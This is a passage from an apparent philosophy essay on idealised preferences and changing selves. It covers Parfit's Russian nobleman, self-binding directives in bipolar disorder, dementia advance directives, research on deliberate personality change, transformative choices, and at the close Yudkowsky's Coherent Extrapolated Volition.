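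Even in Juliet's case, the idealiser should remove the bias from what Juliet+ wants but leave her knowing that Juliet has it. Like the squash player's adviser, who had to allow for the player's temper, Juliet+ has to remember that Juliet will underrate some applicants however sincerely she believes in equality. Juliet+ would probably advise her to read the applications with the names removed and to settle the criteria before meeting anyone. Juliet doesn't need to know her D score to take this advice, and she would lose very little by taking it if she turned out to be less biased than she feared.

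## The Russian nobleman who binds his later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit described a man in conflict with the person he will become. The man is a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard her husband as only the "corrupted later self" of the man she made the promise to.

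By middle age the nobleman has inherited the land and no longer holds his earlier ideals, and he asks his wife to revoke the document. She refuses, and Parfit thinks she is right. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) calls the couple Pyotr and Anna.

The older Pyotr need not be akratic. An akratic landowner would still think that the peasants should have the land, but would ask for it back because he couldn't bear to lose it. Pyotr may instead have come to believe that a man's first duty is to his children. If so, he is acting on his own best judgement. He isn't present-biased either, since he won't return to his socialist views the next day. Unlike a smoker who stakes a deposit on quitting to help him resist a craving, the young Pyotr is guarding against a change in his beliefs about what he ought to do.

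It is less clear whether he is weak-willed in Holton's sense. He made his resolution to withstand exactly this change, and if he changed mainly under the influence of good dinners and rich neighbours, he may have revised it unreasonably. But people also give up youthful politics for good reasons, and Anna might find it hard to tell which had happened.

### Why the ideal self needs a date

As Railton noted, the generic account is strictly about what is good for a person at a particular time, so the young Pyotr and the older Pyotr each have their own ideal self.

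Sometimes it makes no difference whether we idealise the younger Pyotr or the older one. Suppose he gave up socialism because he saw other estates fail after the peasants took them over. The older Pyotr has learned something the younger one didn't know. The idealised versions of both would know how the peasants were likely to manage, so they might well agree.

But suppose he has simply come to care more about his children and less about justice for strangers. Then the young Pyotr+ still wants the peasants to have the land, even knowing how fond he will be of his children, and the older Pyotr+ still wants to keep it, even knowing how the peasants live. Both know the same facts. Phillip Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) raises the same difficulty for prudence in general. Our values change throughout our lives, so what a person counts as good at one time may radically conflict with what he counts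 as good later.

Each ideal self would also know how he came to hold his values. The young man might discover that he became a socialist mainly to annoy his father, and the older man might discover that he gave up socialism because his neighbours laughed at him. Either might change his mind as a result, but possibly neither would.

The answer also depends on whether the account is a theory of what is good for a person or of what he has reason to do. The young Pyotr isn't trying to benefit himself. If only wants about his own life count towards his good, the older man's comfort may outweigh everything else, in which case signing the document would be bad for him. If the account is about his reasons, his hopes for the peasants count in full.

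### Which time's values should count

The simplest view is that a person should choose only by her current values, even if this stops her future self from getting what she wants. Strohmaier and Messerli attribute this view to Yoaav Isaacs in *Preference Change* (2023). It implies that the young Pyotr should sign and the older Pyotr should try to undo what he signed.

This view has trouble with people who don't care about their future. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, imagines a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock without a rope. He knows he could spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair and doesn't care. If only his present desires count, his future pain gives him no reason to be careful. Parfit thought that future agony always gives a person a reason to prevent it now, and that subjectivists couldn't explain this.

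In 2011, Sobel defended the principle that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. By this principle, the young Pyotr has some reason to keep the land for his older self, who will want it. Shemmer objects that Sobel's defence assumes that future concerns count now, which is the point in dispute. Shemmer also imagines that he will one day lose his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich, and he doubts that he must start working towards that fortune today.

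Sobel also has to explain why a childhood wish to become a fireman doesn't give a grown woman a reason to join the fire brigade. He answers by counting only desires about the time at which the person has them. But this would exclude the young Pyotr's wish, which is about what happens to the land years later. As Shemmer points out, it would also exclude this morning's desire to go dancing tonight.

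Krister Bykvist defends the view that a person's values about a period of her life count only if she holds them during that period. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, discusses someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. She can't choose by asking which decision she would regret, because she would regret both. Bykvist argues that she should compare how she would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how she would feel about the life she didn't lead. Suppose that as a wife she would rate marriage at 4 and single life at 6, and that as a single woman she would rate single life at 7 and marriage at 9. On Bykvist's view, she should compare the 4 with the 7 and stay single.

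If we consider only Pyotr's own good, this view seems to favour keeping the land, because he will be contented if he has it and resentful if he doesn't. Bykvist (2022) proposes a similar rule, on which a person's wellbeing at a particular time depends only on her attitudes at that time towards that time. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that this rule seems plausible because we overlook a difference between two kinds of attitude. A young man who loves grapes probably doesn't care whether he will have any when he is old and no longer likes them. But the young Pyotr cares now about what happens to the land later, and Moreno sees no good reason to ignore an attitude like this. Bykvist does allow that such attitudes may affect the value of the person's life as a whole.

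Judging by later values also makes it too easy to do well by changing one's values. Pettigrew imagines a person in an oppressive society who can either work to reduce the oppression or learn to like it. Under a rule that counts only his later satisfaction, he should learn to like it if that would satisfy him more, which Pettigrew finds monstrous. *Well-Being, The Self, and Radical Change* (2019) makes the related point that many very radical changes don't seem good for a person, and that this is hard to explain with theories that measure her future welfare by her attitudes at that time.

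Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people facing such choices should ask which preferences they would prefer to have. The young Pyotr would prefer to remain a socialist. But as Strohmaier and Messerli point out, these second-order preferences can change too, and the older Pyotr may be glad he lost his ideals.

### Giving every self a weight

Pettigrew spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. His solution is to treat a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, and to take a weighted average of what they want. Each self's utility for an option is a number for how much that self values it. To score an option, we multiply each self's utility by that self's weight and add up the results. With three selves, whose weights add up to 1, the formula is:

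> V(option) = w₁ × U₁(option) + w₂ × U₂(option) + w₃ × U₃(option)

Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. She doesn't much value the conformity that police work requires, but she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. Her past and present selves rate police work at 2, and the police officer she would become rates it at 18. All her selves rate conservation work at 6.

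If Aneri gives that future police officer a weight of 0.2, police work scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 18, or 5.2, and she should choose conservation. With a weight of 0.3, police work scores 6.8, and she should join the police. The choice changes when the weight passes one quarter.

The calculation makes sense only if an 18 means the same for both Aneris. Isaacs objects that utilities, as decision theorists usually define them, don't allow such comparisons. Strohmaier and Messerli think the problem is easier for one person's selves than for different people, since her selves resemble one another. But the young and the old Pyotr may care about quite different things, and the comparison matters most when selves differ in this way.

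Pettigrew offers several grounds for setting the weights. A person may owe something to a past self who made sacrifices for her, for instance by saving the money that now gives her a choice. She may also give more weight to selves who share more of her memories, beliefs and experiences, usually those nearer in time. This follows Parfit, who thought that such connections matter more than strict personal identity. She may also favour selves whose values are close to her own, at least on the matter she is deciding. Pettigrew treats few of these considerations as strict requirements of rationality. He asks what weights would be reasonable, which leaves much room for disagreement.

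Weighting later selves by how close their values are to his own helps to protect the young Pyotr from his older self. Suppose the young man rates giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the older man rates keeping it at 15 and giving it away at 0. If the young man gives his own ratings a weight of 0.7 and his older self's a weight of 0.3, giving the land away scores 7 and keeping it scores 4.5, so he should sign. But if the older man will be greedier and rate keeping the land at 30, the same weights give keeping it a score of 9, and the young man should give in merely because his older self will be worse.

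Pettigrew discusses this problem using the case of Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that he will later want the money for his children. He argues that the older self should get less weight the further its values move from the present self's. If the greedier Pyotr's weight falls to 0.15, giving the land away wins by 8.5 to 4.5. But the weight has to fall fast enough, because at 0.25 the two options would tie.

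Averaging also doesn't settle the conflict between the younger and older Pyotr, because each is closest to his own values and so gives them more weight. If the older Pyotr gives himself 0.7 and his younger self 0.3, keeping the land scores 10.5 and giving it away scores 3. The two men still disagree after taking each other's values into account, so the weighted answer, like the idealised one, depends on the date at which it is worked out.

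### Whether Anna should refuse

Pettigrew uses Parfit's explanation of why Anna may refuse to support weighting by values. People can normally release others from promises made to them. Parfit thinks the older Pyotr can't release Anna because, in the sense that matters, he isn't the man she made her promise to.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) argues that this explanation proves too much. If the older Pyotr is a different self, the younger one had no right to give away his inheritance, since on Parfit's view one self's promise can't bind another. Anna will also have changed over twenty years, so her own promise may no longer bind her. She may not be Pyotr's wife any more, because marriage vows end when a spouse dies, in which case she would have no power to revoke the document. Parfit might reply that these changes are a matter of degree. But then the older Pyotr, who still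 has many of the young man's memories and character traits, should keep some right to release her. This seems to be Beck's most serious point, since a man can stop being a socialist without changing much else.

People who think Anna should refuse may also be influenced by the young man's politics. Suppose a young landlord despises socialism, fears he will be converted, and makes his wife promise to keep the estates from the peasants whatever he says later. He is converted, and she holds him to the arrangement. The two cases have the same structure, but many people who admire Anna would not admire this wife. As in the experiments on the true self, they may be siding with the attitude they approve of. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves with morally impermissible values, which might distinguish the cases. But an idealising subjectivist can't easily use this idea, any more than she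 could use Watson's account of value.

### Asking in advance for treatment

Some people with severe mental illness make arrangements somewhat like Pyotr's. In a self-binding directive, a person instructs clinicians, while she is well, to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the Greek hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens.

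In October 2017, researchers sent a survey about self-binding directives to the 20,134 people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 respondents who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought such a directive was definitely or probably a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against it. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the reasons that 565 of these respondents gave in their own words. In this group, 82 per cent were in favour, 7 per cent ambivalent and 12 per cent against. The 77 per cent figure is a better guide to opinion because undecided people were much less likely to explain their answers.

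Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a definite change, and some said they became a different person. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment in time (13 per cent), or benefits to their autonomy and rights (8 per cent). One person who had already given staff permission to detain them wrote that "it gives back the power to me."

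About half of the 65 opponents worried about how directives would work, for instance that a plan might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Forty per cent said that what they think when unwell can still be valid, and the same share feared that directives would violate their rights or show them too little respect. One enjoyed being manic and got a lot done in that state, but expected psychiatrists to press for treatment of mania as well as depression.

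The survey has limits. Only about 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed it, even including carers, and those who gave reasons were mostly well-educated white British women. The question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Respondents also didn't have to sign a self-binding document themselves. But many knew from experience what they were recommending. Of those who gave reasons, 62 per cent had been in hospital for their mental health, and about a third had been detained compulsorily. Supporters were more likely than opponents to have been detained (36 per cent against 25).

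The United Nations committee on disability rights wants to abolish involuntary treatment, though it supports planning in advance. Gergel and colleagues think their results challenge its position, since many patients want to use involuntary treatment to keep control of their lives. But most respondents seemed to assume that clinicians would overrule them only after they had lost capacity, meaning the ability to make decisions about treatment. So they weren't endorsing an arrangement like Pyotr's. In King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives*, researchers who reviewed 50 articles also want pilot schemes to include capacity assessments, informed consent and independent review.

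An idealised preference account handles many of these cases better than it handles Pyotr's. Respondents who become suicidal said that they are convinced at the time that they want to die, and are grateful afterwards that they didn't. At the worst moment, such a person probably can't predict well how they will feel in three months, so Sobel's argument from accurate forecasts supports the directive. Someone who values mania even when well is different. No earlier self has asked anyone to treat the mania, so their directive should cover only depression.

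### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

A patient with dementia may never get better. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She kept losing her place in mystery novels and painted the same picture again and again, but she was one of the happiest people the student had known. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while still healthy, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing dementia. Suppose she then catches pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

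Dworkin thought respect for Margo's autonomy requires doctors to follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole go well by her own convictions. He thought autonomy lets people shape their lives by such convictions. Margo can no longer form new ones, so her old ones still apply. He allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but thought doing so would violate her autonomy.

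Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that many people care less than Dworkin supposed about the shape of their whole lives. People who sign such documents may also know little about what dementia would be like for them. A healthy person can revise her instructions when she learns more, but Margo no longer can. Dresser objected above all that following the document would harm a contented woman for the sake of concerns she no longer has.

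Information might settle some cases of this kind. If the healthy Margo refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and miserable, her ideal self would know that she was going to be happy and might withdraw the refusal. But if she refused because she thought a life without understanding was beneath her, however pleasant, knowing that she would be happy would not change her mind.

Idealising the Margo who has dementia is stranger. To give her full information and sound reasoning, we would have to undo the dementia, and the resulting woman might have the healthy Margo's convictions again. We would then be consulting the woman who signed the document instead of the patient. We could instead imagine an adviser who knows all the facts but cares only about what Margo cares about now, and this adviser would want her to have the antibiotics. Both advisers are fully informed, so requiring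 full information doesn't settle which one to imagine.

### When the earlier self has authority

Dworkin thought capacity was very important. In his view, if a Jehovah's Witness signs a refusal of blood transfusions but later begs for one while competent, doctors should give him the blood. By the same standard, the older Pyotr should be free to change his mind. But it doesn't follow that when someone has lost capacity, her earlier wishes should override her present ones. Doctors could go by what Margo enjoys now, as Dresser recommended.

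It also matters whether the earlier self is likely to return. A person with bipolar disorder will usually recover from an episode and have to live with what happened during it. Dworkin considered a version of the Witness case in which the man begs for blood while temporarily deranged, and would be appalled on recovering to learn that he had received it. Dworkin thought that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. The healthy Margo won't come back to be grateful or appalled. People do follow the wishes of the dead about their funerals, but the dead lose nothing by this, whereas Margo would lose a life she enjoys.

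A further test is whether the person will later endorse what others did to her. According to Gergel and colleagues, a small body of research has found that a substantial proportion of patients later think their involuntary treatment was justified. But Pettigrew shows that later endorsement can mislead. In his example, Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she does conceive now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but this is a poor reason not to wait.

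Deborah's gladness counts for little because the choice itself would produce it. People who deliberately change their own character face the same difficulty. A drug that made patients docile and grateful would also pass the test of later endorsement. Self-binding directives are more convincing when the person already had the approving values before she fell ill, and had regained them after earlier episodes. The expectation that she will return to those values therefore seems the most important of these considerations, because it gives some reason to think the treatment hasn't simply produced her approval.

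The older Pyotr is still competent to decide for himself, nobody expects him to become a socialist again, and he won't thank Anna for refusing. If she ought to refuse anyway, a better reason is that the peasants need the land and may have planned their lives around getting it. She would have that reason even if the young Pyotr had never asked her to promise.

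## People who try to change their own character

Pyotr tried to stop his later self from undoing what he valued, but most people say they would like to be different. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley et al., 2018) reports that about 85 to 95 per cent of people who answer questionnaires on the subject want more of each "Big Five" trait. The Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality, are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. When researchers simply ask people whether they would like to change anything about their personality, about two thirds name something.

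A trait is a lasting pattern in how someone thinks, feels and behaves. PsyPost's *Can you change your personality?* points out that psychologists don't count a person's values as part of her personality. If Nora became calmer, she might value patience as much as before but find it easier to be patient. So the experiments on deliberate personality change mostly concern people who want their conduct to match values they already hold. Wanting to acquire a new value raises different problems, which philosophers have studied more than psychologists have.

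### Wanting to change and working at it

In *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley followed two groups of students for 16 weeks each. The students said which traits they wanted to increase, then rated their own personalities every week. In both groups, students who wanted more of a trait tended to report gaining it, and their reports of daily behaviour changed too.

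*You can change your personality at will* (Jarrett, 2015) describes how Hudson and Fraley also tried to help some of the students. In the first experiment, half of the 135 students listed three ways to change each week. They wrote vague things like "be more sociable", and changed less than the students who got no help. In the second, half of the 151 students planned specific steps, such as phoning a particular friend and inviting him to lunch, and decided in advance what they would do in particular situations. They changed more than the others.

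The changes were small. *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020) combines 12 studies with 2,238 participants. Over 16 weeks, people who strongly wanted to become more extraverted or emotionally stable gained about 0.16 standard deviations more than people whose wish to change was average. That would move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 56 per cent of it. For agreeableness and openness, the difference was only about 0.05 standard deviations.

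Regular contact with researchers may also have helped. Robinson and colleagues measured people twice, a year apart, and found that their goals did not predict how they changed. The University of Arizona's *Want to Change Your Personality?* describes a study in which Erica Baranski deliberately left participants alone between two rounds of questions. Her participants had less success than Hudson's students, who heard from the researchers throughout the term.

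To test whether wanting to change is enough, Hudson and colleagues gave 377 students at two American universities a list of small tasks for the traits they had chosen to change. A student who wanted to be more extraverted might agree to say hello to a stranger, and one who wanted to be more conscientious might tidy the icons on her phone. Every week for 15 weeks, the students rated their personalities, accepted up to four tasks and reported how often they had done the previous week's.

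Students who did more of the tasks gained more extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. A student who did two extraversion tasks a week could expect their extraversion to rise by 0.17 standard deviations over the term, while one who did none could expect it to fall slightly. The evidence for agreeableness was unclear, and students who did more openness tasks became slightly less open. Harder tasks didn't work noticeably better than easy ones.

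Choosing a trait to work on made no clear difference once Hudson and colleagues took account of the tasks completed. Accepting tasks made no difference on average either, but among students who had completed the same number, those who had accepted more tended to lose ground on every trait except openness. They suggest that failing at the tasks may have discouraged people, or that making a plan may have felt like progress. But most students did most of the tasks they accepted, so the numbers accepted and completed were very closely correlated (0.83 to 0.94). The apparent harm from accepting more tasks therefore depends on the few students who completed noticeably fewer than they accepted.

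It is also unclear whether the tasks caused the gains. The researchers didn't randomly assign students to do more of them, and those who did more may have been changing anyway. A student who remembers greeting several strangers may rate herself as more outgoing even if her friends see no difference. Only 115 of the 377 students answered the fifteenth questionnaire, and conscientious students tended to stay in the study longer.

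### What friends noticed

The largest trial so far, described in Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues' *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (2021), recruited 1,523 people for a three-month coaching programme on a phone app. Each participant chose a trait to increase or decrease, and the trial collected reports from other people as well as from the participants. People randomly assigned to wait a month before starting reported less change than those who began immediately.

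People who wanted to increase a trait reported a gain of 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 70 per cent of it. Those who wanted to decrease a trait reported a drop of 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners also reported a smaller increase, of 0.35, in the traits people wanted to increase. They reported a drop of 0.22 in the traits people wanted to decrease, but this could have been due to chance. The changes were still there three months after the programme ended.

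The observers' reports are the best evidence in this field that people can change themselves on purpose, but the observers may have known what their friends were trying to do. The control group waited only a month, so the study had no untreated group to compare with the participants for the rest of the programme or the three months after it.

People who sign up for programmes to change their personality may improve without them. *What Explains Personality Change Intervention Effects?* (Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 2,094 people. Some participants spent three months trying to improve themselves, while others learned to accept themselves as they were. Both groups came to describe their personalities as closer to their ideal, and both felt better. But the second study added a control group of people who only waited, and they changed about as much. The third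 study suggested that the way researchers advertised the programme had attracted people who were likely to report improvement, or had led participants to expect it.

That doesn't refute the phone trial, in which the treated group did change more than the waiting group during the first month. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* describes a small trial of an app with human coaching that also found large gains in conscientiousness, and none among people on the waiting list. But only 44 of its 60 participants, some of whom had multiple sclerosis, were still taking part after 12 weeks. *Leveraging Personality Dynamics for Volitional Personality Change Interventions* describes the effects of such programmes as generally small and variable.

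Psychologists have also begun to use implicit measures to check what people say about themselves. In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*, Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) followed 165 people aged 19 to 78 through eight weekly classes and for a year afterwards. On questionnaires, participants became more extraverted and emotionally stable. They changed only on extraversion in a version of the Implicit Association Test, which measured how readily they linked each trait with themselves. Older people changed about as much as younger ones. The analysis included no control group, so it can't show how much of the change the classes caused.

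If Nora took such a class, she might therefore describe herself as calm before she reacted calmly at minute forty. The test wouldn't settle whether she had changed, since it measures how she associates words with herself and not what she does with the reading book. In *Volitional Personality Development*, Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026) want future trials to include direct measures of behaviour, reports from people who know the participants, longer follow-ups and control groups that get another programme instead of just waiting. They also warn that such programmes could pressure people to conform. A quiet employee may want to be more outgoing only because her manager keeps promoting louder colleagues.

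### How much people expect to change

*The End of History Illusion* (2013), by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, suggests that people underestimate how much they will change even when they aren't trying to. It reports studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described their present personality or values and then answered as they would have done ten years earlier. Others predicted how they would answer ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds expected by 40 with the change that 40-year-olds remembered since 30.

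At every age, people expected less change in the coming decade than people ten years older reported in the past one. Young people expected and remembered more change than old people did. In another of the studies, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay an average of only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

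The older people may have misremembered how much they had changed. A woman of 40 might exaggerate how frivolous she was at 30 because she likes to think she has grown up. Quoidbach and colleagues compared their results for personality with an American survey that had measured the same adults twice, about ten years apart. People remembered about as much change as the survey found, but predicted less. However, the survey used different questions, and it couldn't be used to check the results for values, which matter more here.

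Comparing predicted with reported change also raises a statistical problem. Suppose a man thinks he is equally likely to become one point more or one point less concerned with success. His best guess is that he won't change, though he is certain that he will. Ten years later he will report a change of one point. He will seem to have underestimated how much he would change, when he was only unsure of the direction. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to deal with this by also asking people directly how much they had changed or would change, and again found a gap. The concert prices are weaker evidence, since people may allow for ten years of inflation, and an old favourite band may not be as good as it was.

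In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents thought the Big Five changed less than nearly everything else on the list. In eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people, these traits changed on average about as much as things like income, health and life satisfaction, and often more. If people underestimate how much their own personality will change, they may just be applying a mistaken belief about people in general. This study doesn't test values either.

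If people do underestimate how much their values will change, an idealiser can correct the estimate like any other false belief. Nora+ would know that Nora will probably care about somewhat different things at fifty-five. She might therefore be reluctant to recommend irreversible plans, but she couldn't infer from this knowledge alone which values Nora ought to acquire.

### Learning to love music

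In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who are trying to acquire a value. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class to come to love classical music. Suppose the student is called Ruth. She finds symphonies dull and has to pinch herself to stay awake. She can't explain very well what is good about them, because that is largely what she hopes to learn.

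Ruth is taking the class to learn to appreciate music, not for the grade. If she got top marks and still found symphonies dull, she would think the class had failed. She doesn't yet listen for the reason a music lover does, or she wouldn't need the class. Callard says she acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value she hasn't fully grasped. To keep going, she may need a motive she already has, such as pleasing her teacher or the promise of chocolate afterwards. But she knows this motive falls short of the real reason for listening, and she expects to understand that reason better as she learns.

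Ruth's reason is hard to explain by her present desires. She has a second-order desire to love music, so on Lewis's account she already values it. But if she wants to love music only because cultured people do, she would be satisfied with anything that made her seem cultured. If she wants to love it because it is worth loving, her desire depends on something she can't yet describe. She might begin by thinking that loving music means enjoying tunes, and later decide that she had been aiming at the wrong thing. Satisfying her desire as she first understood it would then have given her less than she wanted.

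Strohmaier and Messerli note that preference change can include gaining a preference where a person had none. This is part of what happens to Ruth. In September she has no view about whether one performance of a quartet is better than another, so an idealiser would have no preference of hers to improve.

A fully informed self has the opposite problem. Ruth+ knows exactly what music is like, so she can love it for the reasons that music lovers do, but those aren't yet Ruth's reasons. Ruth is going to the class partly because she thinks she is missing something, and Ruth+ isn't missing anything. It is also unclear how Ruth+ came to know what music is like, since nobody learns to hear what is good in a quartet just by learning facts about quartets. If full information includes having a trained ear, the idealiser has given Ruth+ the results of the education that Ruth is deciding whether to have.

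The idealiser's best reply is that she is explaining what makes the class worth taking, not what Ruth is thinking. Lonnie didn't know why water would be good for him either. If Ruth+ would want Ruth to take the class, Ruth has a reason to take it, and she can act on that reason even if she understands it badly. Her teacher's enthusiasm and the few bars that have moved her are evidence of what Ruth+ would want. This also explains why Ruth defers to the person she hopes to become, since that person will know more about music. If it turns out that Ruth can't tell one chord from another, the idealiser can say that the class wasn't good for her, though it was sensible to try.

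This reply works as long as the training teaches Ruth something. When she learns to notice a theme returning in another key, she discovers a feature of the music, so Sobel's argument from accurate forecasts applies. But people also grow fond of things through repetition, or because their friends like them. With enough practice and good company, Ruth might come to love gambling just as sincerely. The fact that Ruth would love something after training therefore isn't enough for Ruth+ to recommend it. The idealiser has to separate what Ruth discovered through the training from what she merely came to like because of it, as with the man whose brain heroin had changed.

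Callard can say that Ruth is learning to see a value that was there before she cared about it. An idealising subjectivist can't say this, but for music it seems to be enough that they can say there was something Ruth couldn't hear, and that she would want to listen to it if she could.

### Choices nobody can picture in advance

Ruth can try a few symphonies and give up. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers choices that can't be tried out first. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has had it. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, is an example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what a person cares about or who she takes herself to be, which tasting durian won't do for most people. Paul thinks that having a first child is often both, and compares it to becoming a vampire. All the vampires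 say they are delighted, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires.

People often make big decisions by imagining what each life would be like and choosing the better one. To follow decision theory, they must weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. Paul argues that a woman who has never had a child can't find the utility of parenthood by imagining it, because she can't accurately imagine being a parent. Even if she could, parenthood might change what she values, and she would have to decide whether to go by the values she has now or those she would have later.

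Pettigrew replies that she can treat the missing utility as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose she values life without children at 7. Based on what parents like her report, she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would value parenthood at 10 and a 30 per cent chance that she would value it at 2. The expected utility of parenthood is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6, so she should have the child. If the chance of the better outcome were 60 per cent, the expected utility would be 6.8 and she shouldn't. Elizabeth Harman has argued similarly that someone can learn from other people's testimony whether an experience would be good for her, even if she doesn't know what it would be like.

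Paul replies that someone who chooses this way lets statistics about strangers replace her own view of her future. That seems a real loss, but it doesn't seem to make the choice irrational. People choose operations partly by what happened to other patients, and we don't usually think this makes the decision any less theirs. Paul's point about changing values is stronger. Parents' gladness, like Deborah's, may come from the choice itself, and however many parents the woman asks, she won't learn from them how much weight to give to the person she would become.

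An ideal adviser avoids the first problem if she can know what parenthood would be like for this woman, though Rosati doubted that anyone could appreciate such different lives from the inside. The adviser still faces the second problem, because she has to judge both lives by somebody's values.

Paul suggests that the woman instead base her choice on whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become. She can answer this without knowing what she would find. But curiosity seems a weak reason for having a child if she also has good evidence that she would be miserable.

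### Forecast, commitment or preference

Nora can say in September that she wants to be a calmer person and still fully expect to be shouting at Christmas, just as Frankfurt's unwilling addict expects to take the drug. If she fails to change, that would falsify a prediction that she would become calmer, but it wouldn't show that she had never wanted to. Such wishes do contain some information about the future, since the students who wanted to change tended to report changing. But an idealiser doesn't need Nora's forecast, because Nora+ can make a better one.

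Nora may also be committing herself, for example by agreeing to leave the kitchen for two minutes whenever she feels her voice rising. The commitment matters to an adviser because it can change what Nora will do. If she would keep to it, Nora+ should recommend it, for the same reason that Portmore would tell Professor Procrastinate to accept the review if a promise would make him write it. If she would only announce it and then fail every evening, Nora+ might tell her to say nothing and get the boy assessed. But a commitment can't show that its aim is good, since a father may work just as hard at becoming stricter with his children and keep every promise he makes to himself.

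An idealised preference account can improve only the part of the wish that is a preference. To find out whether Nora has such a preference, we could ask whether she would still want to be calm if it took no effort. If she would, an idealiser can ask whether she would still want it once she knew what it would be like, including that she might have waited even longer to ring the school if she had been calmer. In the studies by Krämer and colleagues, people's descriptions of their ideal personality stayed much the same over the months in which their descriptions of themselves moved towards it. This suggests that such preferences are steady enough to be worth examining, though it doesn't show that they are well informed.

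Ruth would probably refuse a pill that made her adore symphonies overnight without helping her to hear anything new in them. She wants to love music because of what she hears in it, and an idealiser can use that preference even though she can't yet fill in the details. The preference also gives the idealiser a reason that comes from Ruth herself to reject a Ruth+ who merely finds the sound pleasant.

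The woman deciding whether to have a child may not be able to make this distinction. Loving a child is partly seeing what that child is like and partly an attachment that most parents would have formed to any child they had. She may want the attachment too, and not mind that it won't come from insight. If so, she already has a preference about what should change her, and an idealiser can inform that preference with everything known about parents like her. If she has no such preference, telling her how glad she would be afterwards won't give her one.

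## Building an AI to act on idealised preferences

Some writers on AI have considered building something to play the role that philosophers imagine for A+. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very advanced AI should work out what everyone would want under better conditions, and act where those wishes would agree. "Volition" is his word for something close to an idealised preference, and the AI would extrapolate it from a detailed model of each person's mind.

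Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Anyone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him, like someone who brings Lonnie his milk. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who is asked how to program an AI. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. But even without that education, Fred wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, though he may never have seen one.

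Yudkowsky was describing a goal, not a way to build the AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later exposition, recommends this goal only to people who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue something so complicated, and says that a first AI should probably carry out limited tasks instead.

### How the AI would improve people

Yudkowsky's summary of the goal begins with what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. The diamond example is a case of knowing more. Thinking faster would help a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find a much simpler way if he thought for another week. Sobel's argument from accurate forecasts supports both improvements.

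It doesn't support the next clause, about what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he really just hates Steve, but also that he thinks hatred never justifies killing. Fred hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that no such beings exist. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

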